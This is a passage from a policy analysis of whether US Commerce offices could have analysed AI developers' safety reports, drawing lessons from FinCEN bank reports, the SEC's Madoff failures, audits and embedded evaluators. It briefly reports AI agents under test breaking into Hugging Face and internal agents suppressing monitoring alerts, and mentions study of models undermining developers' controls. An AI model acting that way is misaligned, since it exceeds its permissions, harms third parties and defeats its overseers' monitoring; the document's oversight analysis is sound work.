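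Some of the figures in BIS's budget requests are wrong or inconsistent. Its 2025 request claimed that licence applications had risen by "over 250%" since 2006, from 14,966 to 38,398, but that is an increase of 157 per cent. The 2026 request gives the average caseload as 26 per agent in one place and 23 in another. Adding the 193 agents it requested to the existing 150 or so would reduce the caseload from 23 to about ten, the top of BIS's target range. BIS also wanted to keep about one technical expert for every five investigators, but the 19 new experts it requested would leave one for every six or seven.

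BIS did not explain why it chose three analysts to handle the developers' reports, but it estimated that companies would spend 5,000 hours on their answers. Three analysts each working about 1,700 hours a year could have spent an hour reading for each of those hours, so three may have been enough to get through the reports. They would still have needed help from someone who could tell a sound model test from a weak one, and BIS had not included such a person among the three.

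## What happens when agencies receive more reports than they can analyse

Commerce never had to analyse a full series of quarterly AI reports, so the closest evidence comes from agencies that received large amounts of information or accurate warnings. The Treasury Department collects far more bank reports than investigators open. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received only a few complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff, but the staff who handled them did not understand their significance.

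### Bank reports that nobody opens

American banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report names the people involved and describes the transaction. Casinos and money-transfer businesses must file these reports too. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps them in a database that police and federal investigators can search. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like part of a crime.

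FinCEN (2025) counted 20.5 million currency reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, together about 69,000 a day. The total is still growing, and the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, cites a FinCEN figure of more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds in 2025.

Investigators open few of the currency reports. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), businesses filed more than 167 million of them from 2014 to 2023, and law-enforcement agencies opened about 9 million, or 5.4 per cent, through FinCEN's portal. During 2023, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the decade's reports, including those that some agencies opened in their own copies of the database.

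The share of reports opened is only a rough measure of the share used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or read the main details on a search screen without opening anything. Officials at two agencies that use the reports heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a relevant report, so the share used is probably not much higher than the share opened.

Reports that agencies open often can also be hard to use. In 2023 agencies opened 52 per cent of the reports that named more than 50 people, compared with 2.3 per cent of all reports. A report with more names turns up in more searches, but some officials said these long reports were hard to interpret and produced false matches.

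Most large cash transactions are legal, and food shops, restaurants and petrol stations appear most often in the reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have cut reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

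FinCEN knew little about which reports were useful. It had records of which ones investigators opened but did not use them to find out, and it relied partly on surveys of the agencies that use the reports. According to GAO, only 2 to 10 per cent of those surveyed between 2018 and 2022 replied.

### An archive that proves useful later

Investigators nevertheless value the database. In GAO's survey, which 60 per cent of agencies answered, an estimated 91 per cent considered currency reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, and 47 per cent searched them as standard practice in every case. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and may find a bank account that nobody knew about. This takes minutes because nobody has to read the millions of reports about other people.

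| Measure of use | Result |
|---|---|
| Currency reports from 2014 to 2023 that agencies opened through FinCEN's portal | 5.4% |
| Active FBI investigations directly linked to currency or suspicious activity reports, 2023 | 15.4% |
| Tax-crime investigations in which the main subject appeared in a bank report, 2025 | Almost 89% |
| Tax-crime investigations that began with a bank report, 2025 | 11.7% |

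The FBI figure comes from FinCEN (2024), which gives a higher share of 36.9 per cent for the bureau's organised-crime drug cases. The tax-crime figures cover the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and appear in CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. The Cato Institute attributes the 11.7 per cent to suspicious activity reports alone and adds that currency reports started 9.2 per cent of investigations. Either way, the reports help with existing cases far more often than they start new ones.

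Currency reports are particularly poor at alerting agencies to new cases. Between 2020 and 2022, IRS investigators opened about 35 cases a year from these reports. Businesses filed roughly 18 million a year, so the IRS opened about one case for every half a million reports. Other agencies may have opened many more, but few keep count. An estimated 64 per cent of agencies also told GAO that they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

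Reports can be very useful in some investigations. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's awards. Investigators in those cases had reviewed 8,582 filings, and the prosecutions produced 178 convictions. Agencies nominate their best cases, so these figures don't show how useful the filings usually are.

Some reports become useful only after years in storage. Agencies opened 5.7 per cent of currency reports within three years of filing, and by the end of 2023 they had opened 7.6 per cent of those filed in 2014. Analysts also study several years of reports together. For example, FinCEN's publications for 2025 include an analysis of Chinese money-laundering networks from 2020 to 2024 (FinCEN, 2026). Reports can have an effect even if nobody opens them, because criminals who know about the threshold split their cash into smaller sums, which makes banks suspicious. Financial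 institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of this splitting a year from 2019 to 2023.

An archive of AI reports could have served a similar purpose. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's network, investigators could look up what the developer had known months earlier about the model's hacking ability. That would help them establish responsibility and might show which warning signs to look for in other models. The archive would not have prevented the attack, and it would be harder to search than currency reports, which have standard boxes for names and account numbers. Two AI companies may describe the same dangerous ability in different words.

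People also stop consulting an archive if they cannot rely on it. In early 2024 FinCEN began collecting information on who owns American companies and let six federal law-enforcement agencies search it. Their searches fell sharply that October and generally stayed low until March 2026, according to GAO (2026). FinCEN blames lawsuits, changes to the programme and its own rule of March 2025, which exempted about 99 per cent of the entities previously required to report. The rule came five months after the fall began, so it can explain only why use stayed low.

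### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with new investors' money and calling it profit. He confessed in December 2008. At a September 2009 hearing, published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify the Bernard* (2010), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee put the theft at $50 billion or more.

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general (its internal watchdog), counted six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff that had reached the agency since 1992 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent versions of the most detailed one in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003 a hedge-fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading options (contracts to buy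 or sell shares at a set price) in the volumes he claimed. In 2004 SEC staff came across e-mails in another firm's files that explained, step by step, why Madoff's account of his options trading could not be true.

The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business, and in several of them the staff caught him contradicting himself. But the teams that examined him in 2004 and 2005 were relatively inexperienced, and Kotz told senators that examiners who specialised in brokers had not understood investment management. The teams looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of his customers' orders. The enforcement staff who received Markopolos's 2005 complaint spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

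A simple check would have exposed Madoff. Examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, for independent records of his trades, but they never sent it because they thought the records would take too long to review. There would have been very little to review, because Madoff was not making the trades he reported to investors. In the other examination, a financial institution told an SEC official that Madoff's account had shown no activity during the period in question. The official did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

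Staff in the SEC's Boston office found Markopolos's complaint convincing and wanted an investigation, but they passed it to New York, where Madoff worked. The head of the Boston office wrote to his New York counterpart to stress its importance, and Boston later checked that someone had taken the case. The New York staff discounted the complaint, partly because Markopolos was not an insider. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that one branch chief took an "instant dislike" to him and declined a thick file of evidence. The SEC had relevant expertise but lost the benefit of it when one office handed the case to another. A warning passed between BIS and NIST would have faced the same risk.

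The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection to Madoff influenced the staff who examined or investigated him.

The role of funding is less clear. The SEC argued afterwards that it needed more money, but Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, replied that the agency "does not know how to use the information and resources it already has". He had a point, since a letter costs almost nothing and private firms with no legal power to demand records had concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. But supervisors had also cut examinations short to get through more of them each year, and a larger staff might have eased that pressure. Carrying out all of Kotz's draft recommendations would also require money. They included assigning people with the right expertise,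 checking samples of trades with independent parties, and giving investigations enough supervision and support from the start.

The unsuccessful examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at his business, which reassured some of them. An AI developer could use a government review in the same way if the review was too weak to find a problem.

BIS would have been in a worse position than the SEC in one respect. Markopolos and the hedge-fund manager were outsiders who had already done the analysis and reached an unfavourable conclusion. The AI reports would have come from the companies whose models were in question, so they would have been more like the answers Madoff gave his examiners.

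### Two explanations of why information goes unused

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, examines how American agencies make rules, starting with those on pollution and toxic chemicals. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, and the agency must consider every comment. Commenters don't have to be brief or clear, which Wagner calls "filter failure". This rewards companies with large technical and legal staffs, because they can send more studies, letters and objections than officials and public-interest groups can keep up with. A company does not have to persuade opponents who can no longer afford to take part. Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the control a company gains over a rule through the cost of dealing with its information.

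This can happen even when officials resist the pressure and the company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. That makes the theory relevant to AI reports, because a cautious developer might attach every test log to avoid being accused of hiding something. A reader at BIS could then spend weeks finding the one result that mattered.

Wagner's theory is about rulemaking, which differs from a reporting system. BIS would have written the questions, could have asked for a two-page summary, and would not have had to answer every point a company made. Currency reports fit only half of the theory. FinCEN has far too much information and a poor filter, but banks do not gain control over the agency by filing more reports, and many would prefer to file fewer. Wagner's account is most useful as a warning about long, technical answers from a company that knows much more than the office reading them. Confidentiality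 would make the problem worse, since the outside groups that might challenge a company's claims would never see them.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a different explanation in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They studied laws that make companies disclose information to the public, and found that disclosure works when the information becomes part of its users' routine decisions. For example, diners can use a hygiene letter grade posted at a restaurant's door when choosing where to eat, without looking up an inspection report.

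This fits the bank reports well. Investigators search the database because looking up a suspect is already part of their work, and the search takes little effort. It also helps to explain the Madoff case. Examiners had limited time and a planned scope, and when junior staff wanted to pursue other questions, supervisors told them those were outside it. Taking the complaint seriously would have meant interrupting the routine. Fung, Graham and Weil wrote mainly about members of the public, such as consumers and investors, so their finding applies to confidential government reports only by analogy. It still suggests asking, for any AI reporting system, which official has to make a decision with the report in hand, and on what date.

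### AI reports in Europe, California and New York

Few governments have much experience yet with receiving more AI reports than they can analyse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, sent developers its first binding requests for information in August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents are not enough to answer a question, and can fine a company that supplies false information. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office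 to a risk. The office can therefore check a developer's account against other evidence, which the SEC never properly did with Madoff's, but it needs skilled testers to do this.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and knows how to raise an alarm quickly, but judging a summary of a model test requires different skills. SB 53 does not set a staffing level or provide a budget for that work.

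New York's RAISE Act gives the job to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department is used to questioning companies that know more about their business than it does. But as in California, the office will need people who understand frontier models, and it will have to hire them from the same small pool as CAISI and the AI Office.

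Incident reports are easier to use than the quarterly reports BIS proposed, because something has already happened and officials know from the deadline when to pay attention. But a developer has to notice the incident and recognise it as reportable. Regular reports on tests can reveal a danger earlier, but officials have to work out whether anything is wrong.

### How far the comparisons reach

The bank reports and the AI reports differ most in the number of filers. FinCEN receives reports from about 324,000 financial institutions and other filers. BIS expected at most 15 developers to report, which would have meant 60 reports a year. In 2024, FinCEN received that many currency and suspicious activity reports about every 75 seconds on average. A single official could have opened every AI report, so the 5.4 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate the share that BIS would have left unread.

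The number of reports might have grown, because a fixed computing threshold covers more models as computing becomes cheaper, much as inflation brought ordinary cash transactions above $10,000. But BIS could have raised the threshold, and even several hundred reports a year would be few compared with what FinCEN receives.

Each AI report would also have been much harder to read than a currency report, which describes a single transaction. The Madoff complaints are a closer match, since there were only six in 16 years and each required knowledge that the readers often lacked. The match is still imperfect, because whether Madoff made the trades had a definite answer that independent records could settle, while no independent organisation holds comparable records of what an unreleased model can do.

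AI reports would also go out of date faster than bank reports. A bank account number from 2014 can still identify a suspect in 2023, while a test result may describe a model that its developer replaced within months. Officials who read an AI report a year late could still learn something about the developer's honesty or the general direction of the technology, but they would miss the period when a warning about that model was most useful.

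## Whether full disclosure would have gone unused

The argument that the Commerce offices would have left developers' reports unused, however complete, rests on three premises:

1. A report reduces a danger only if an official understands it and does something as a result.
2. BIS and the institute had too little money, staff and technical means to understand most of what developers could have told them, and too little power to act on the rest.
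3. Nobody else in the government would have done this work for them.

If all three premises are true, a duty to disclose everything would have changed little. The two offices' budgets and staffing support part of the second premise but are irrelevant to the others. The first premise leaves out any effect a report has before an official opens it, such as making the developer more careful. The third covers only two small offices and leaves out the rest of the government.

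### Wasted, underused or premature

"Changed little" can mean several things. The reports might have been wasted, meaning the government would have made the same decisions without them. They might have been underused, meaning officials would have caught some dangers but missed others that a better-staffed office would have found. Or wider disclosure might have been premature, because Congress should have paid for analysts first. A single useful report would disprove the claim of waste but not the claim of underuse. Wider disclosure could have been premature even if most reports were useful.

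The argument that the reports would have been wasted is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have made it in print. BIS came closest when it warned Congress that it could not carry out the reporting requirements without more money, but that warning was part of a budget request.

The claim that disclosures would have been underused has more support. Kolt and colleagues list the recipients' lack of capacity as one obstacle to any reporting scheme. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said that audits and red-team tests need resources, only some of which the government already has. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was an "unfunded mandate", shortly before Congress approved its first $10 million.

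In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter asking Congress to grant NIST's full request for AI work. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped lead the campaign, warned that NIST could not fulfil its mission on AI without "immediate, adequate financial support". Kolt and colleagues wrote about governments in general, and the campaigners about NIST. None of them applied the point to the files BIS would have held, so that step is also a reconstruction.

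No one seems to have argued in print, either, that analysts should have come before wider disclosure. Six months before Biden's order, Anthropic asked for $15 million for NIST's work on AI measurement and standards and called the idea "shovel-ready", according to VentureBeat. Recommending a simple step that lawmakers could take at once is different from asking them to delay reporting duties until the money arrived. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations*, released in January 2025, asked for both NIST's funding and a system for reporting AI incidents, so the group evidently saw no need to choose between them.

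### An invented calculation

The figures in this example are invented, and they show only how the argument works. Suppose 100 facts about a model matter for public safety. The developer discloses 60 of them, officials understand 30 per cent of those, and 30 per cent of what they understand leads to action. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.4 per cent, so between five and six of the original 100 facts have an effect. (Agencies also opened 5.4 per cent of currency reports through FinCEN's portal, but the match is a coincidence.)

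| Invented case | Disclosed | Understood | Acted on | Facts that have an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Full disclosure | 100% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Three times the analysis | 60% | 90% | 30% | 16.2% |
| Full disclosure, no authority to act | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Three times the analysis, no authority to act | 60% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

More analysis does better than full disclosure here because it starts from a lower level. Disclosure can rise by only two-thirds before it reaches 100 per cent, while analysis can more than triple. If the two starting figures are swapped, so that developers disclose 30 per cent and officials understand 60 per cent of that, the starting result is still 5.4 per cent, but full disclosure raises it to 18 per cent and perfect analysis to only 9. Nobody has measured either rate for the reports BIS was to receive, so the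 calculation can't show where the government should have put its effort. It also leaves out the resources each change would have needed. Full disclosure would have taken some staff time at the companies, while tripling the government's analysis would have required a larger budget.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that changing one leaves the others the same, which is unlikely in an office with a fixed number of staff. Officials who have time to understand 18 facts will still understand about 18 if the developer sends 100 instead of 60. The share they understand then falls from 30 to 18 per cent, and the result stays at 5.4 per cent. The extra disclosure is therefore wasted if officials choose what to read at random. But if they can tell from a summary which results look worst, a longer list gives them better material to choose from.

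The facts also differ in importance. A developer that withholds 40 of 100 facts may withhold those that would embarrass it most, which may also be the ones officials most need. The rise from 5.4 to 9 per cent could then greatly understate the value of full disclosure.

Better analysis can also increase disclosure, because people who understand model tests notice what is missing and ask for it. If tripling the analysis also raised disclosure from 60 to 75 per cent, the result would be about 20 per cent instead of 16.2. Authority can reduce disclosure if developers who fear a penalty look less hard for problems. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest "safe harbor" rules, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting.

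The zeros in the table are also too strict, because an official can warn another agency or call the developer without the power to compel either.

### Objections to the argument

So few developers would have reported that one person could have read everything they sent, but checking whether a claim is true takes much more work than reading it. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had specialists and a cooperative developer, and it was checking a single argument. BIS planned to have three analysts for all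 the developers' reports, each of which would have covered several dangers.

The government also had experts outside the two offices. In June 2026, Trump's order on testing models' hacking abilities assigned benchmark development to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, so a small office's work can feed into a larger effort. This outside expertise is a strong objection to the third premise, but a President had to assign the work, and he assigned only the part about hacking. Nobody had publicly arranged anything similar for the BIS reports in 2024.

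Reports can also become useful after years in storage, as the bank reports did, and a 2026 AI incident shows how. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the company's own admission that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Within weeks, an office whose main job was not regulating AI models had used a disclosure as evidence. However, OpenAI had made that admission in public, and it is far from clear that a state attorney general could have obtained the same information from BIS's confidential files.

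Kolt and colleagues expect information from developers to help policymakers obtain the resources they need. An agency that can describe a real danger has a better case for money than one that can only say it might find some. But BIS could have published only aggregate figures, so any public appeal would have been rather vague. On the usual budget calendar, a danger revealed in early 2024 would have shaped the fiscal year 2026 request, and many of the models concerned would have been out of date by the time the money arrived. An office also has to understand a report before it can use it to ask for more staff, so the least capable office would gain least from this effect.

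A very alarming report might have needed little analysis. If a developer had told BIS that its new model could design a working biological weapon, the Under Secretary would surely have called the White House that day. Something similar happened in public in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company's Claude Mythos Preview model was perhaps the clearest example of how AI's power and risks had become undeniable. Trump signed his testing order in June, two months after UK AISI tested the model. It is hard to know how much the model influenced the order, but its hacking ability clearly got officials' attention.

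This objection defeats the claim of waste, which requires that not even one such report would have made a difference. The claim of underuse still holds, because Anthropic had recognised the danger in its own model and wanted people to know about it. A developer that overlooked a danger, or played it down, would have sent BIS a report that gave nobody a reason to make an urgent call. Officials also need some expertise to recognise false alarms, or the White House will pay less attention to later calls.

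A reporting duty may also change what developers do before they report. Kolt and colleagues suggest that having to report test results could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety. A manager who must tell the government about a weak test may decide to run a better one, which would reduce risk even if nobody used the report. The effect would probably fade, though, if developers learned that nobody at BIS could tell a weak test from a good one. They would have found out quickly, because there were only a few firms and all of them were in regular contact with the government.

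### Whether authority was the tighter limit

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the main limit was legal authority, not money. Suppose the institute had found in late 2024 that an unreleased model gave serious help to people trying to make biological weapons. An unlimited budget would have let it repeat the test until no expert doubted the result, but neither office could have stopped the developer from releasing the model.

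Conversely, if Commerce had been able to block a release but had nobody who could interpret a test, it would have had no sound basis for using that power. It might have blocked a harmless model or, more likely, never blocked anything.

Which limit mattered more would have depended on whether the developer accepted the finding and how much it would lose by acting on it. After reviewing the section on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report, though METR had no legal power to require this. When a developer is willing to listen, a persuasive analysis can be enough, and more capacity leads directly to more changes. But rewriting part of a report takes little effort, so this case tells us little about whether the same company would delay a profitable model for three months while its competitors went ahead, if a reviewer recommended it.

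When a finding would be expensive for a developer to act on, a lack of authority limits oversight more than a lack of funding, and Trump's 2026 order did not change that. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. If customers begin to expect a government test, a developer that skips it may lose business. That would give testers some influence without a new law, though a company could still decide that an early release was worth the lost goodwill.

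California has more power over OpenAI than either Commerce office had over any developer's release. Attorney General Rob Bonta can demand documents, and he has asked a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Even so, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state's complaint describes the company's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations. If the state is right, a lack of disclosure was the main limit on oversight in this case, even though the office had lawyers and legal power. This is a reason to doubt the invented calculation's assumption that developers would have disclosed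 most of what mattered.

A fully funded institute could have done a good deal without new powers. It could have tested every important model from the developers that agreed to take part, and retested each one after updates. Its biologists and security researchers could have helped BIS write its questions and read the answers, if lawyers had approved the arrangement. When a test revealed a new hacking ability, the institute could have warned the agencies that protect hospitals and power companies, so that vulnerable systems could be repaired before the model's release. It could have advised federal agencies on which models were safe to buy, which matters to companies that want government contracts. Published results would have helped customers compare models and given Congress evidence for deciding whether to grant stronger powers.

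All of these measures depend on persuading someone else to act. They would have been most valuable for dangers that a developer could easily fix or that potential victims could defend themselves against. They would have helped least if the developer disagreed with the finding and potential victims had no defence, as might be the case with a new pathogen. The offices' lack of authority therefore limited what good analysis could achieve, and their lack of capacity kept them well below that limit.

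### Charging developers fees

Congress could let Commerce charge developers for reading their reports and testing their models, as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their applications. Few developers would pay, but they are rich. The $5.6 million that BIS requested for reports from developers and cluster owners would come to about $373,000 each if split among 15 developers. The $27 million that Trump requested for CAISI would come to $5.4 million each if split among the five developers with testing agreements. If Congress set the fee per model, revenue would also rise with the workload.

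Fees would make the offices less dependent on yearly appropriations, provided that Congress let them keep the money. They would work better for compulsory reports than for voluntary tests, because a developer could avoid a testing fee by declining the test. An office that gets a fifth of its budget from one company also has a reason not to upset it. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fee in law, so that no company could negotiate it or withhold it after an unfavourable result.

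One small example of what partners might pay is the institute's consortium, whose agreement set a membership fee of $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat. If all 280-plus members had paid, the fees would have totaled about $280,000, enough to fund one specialist and part of another.

### Requiring independent audits

A law could instead make each developer hire an independent auditor and send the results to the government. An Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with more than 30 authors, calls for rigorous outside assessments of leading companies' safety and security practices. Kolt and colleagues propose that auditors approved by regulators help detect misreporting, the task BIS was least able to do.

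Audits have a practical advantage over a larger government office because the developer pays for them. The work doesn't have to wait for an appropriation, and an audit firm can offer salaries that federal pay rules forbid. Audits also make the government's task easier, since judging whether an auditor was competent and looked in the right places takes less time than repeating the tests. That judgment still takes some expertise, however, and an office with no technical staff would be as likely to accept a weak audit as a weak report.

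The main weakness of audits is that auditors depend on the companies they examine. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are vulnerable to this dependence because they are small organisations. An auditor with three possible clients could lose a third of its market by writing one harsh report. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help to fund them and assign them to audits, so that companies could not choose the most lenient. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but somebody would have to fund the clearinghouse and give it power over assignments, which would bring back some of the expense and need for government authority that audits were supposed to avoid.

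NTIA suggests that independent evaluation may also depend on legal changes that make auditors liable for bad work and protect outside researchers from lawsuits.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month their companies and several others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to use independent outside auditors or evaluators.

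Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls a model, which testers who see only the model can't judge. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. It applies equally to the institute's 2024 tests, which took place shortly before each model's release.

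The first arrangements differ a good deal in how much evaluators can see and publish.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
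| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Two reports, with redactions if OpenAI requests them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, but may publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. BIS faced the same problem with the reports it wanted to collect and solved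 it by keeping them confidential, whereas METR's arrangement lets the public learn at least the conclusions.

OpenAI announced its programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first evaluators, and includes rules on conflicts of interest and on talking to employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. The BIS survey would have asked companies to describe their tests, and BIS staff would have seen almost none of this material.

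Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the access is not what Altman described. He also quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

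That restriction is less severe than it sounds, because Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. But employees also have to be willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks before its announcement, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward.

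Evaluators can have the same financial conflicts of interest as auditors. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. It pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to need the fee, but it has a wider business relationship with Anthropic to protect. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

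A nonprofit evaluator can raise a lot of money. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, more than six times CAISI's budget for the year, though it may spend the money over a longer period. An outside group also has to protect what it learns. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

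Embedded evaluators can therefore supply much of the analysis that the Commerce offices could not afford, and they may see more than BIS would have seen in its reports. But a developer can end the arrangement or let it expire, as Apollo's will after four months. If METR publishes a finding of serious danger at Anthropic, no official has a duty to read it or respond. CAISI could assign two or three specialists to follow these reports, question the evaluators and brief the relevant agencies. That would cost well under $1 million a year in salaries and benefits, but the developers would still decide whether to delay or change a model.
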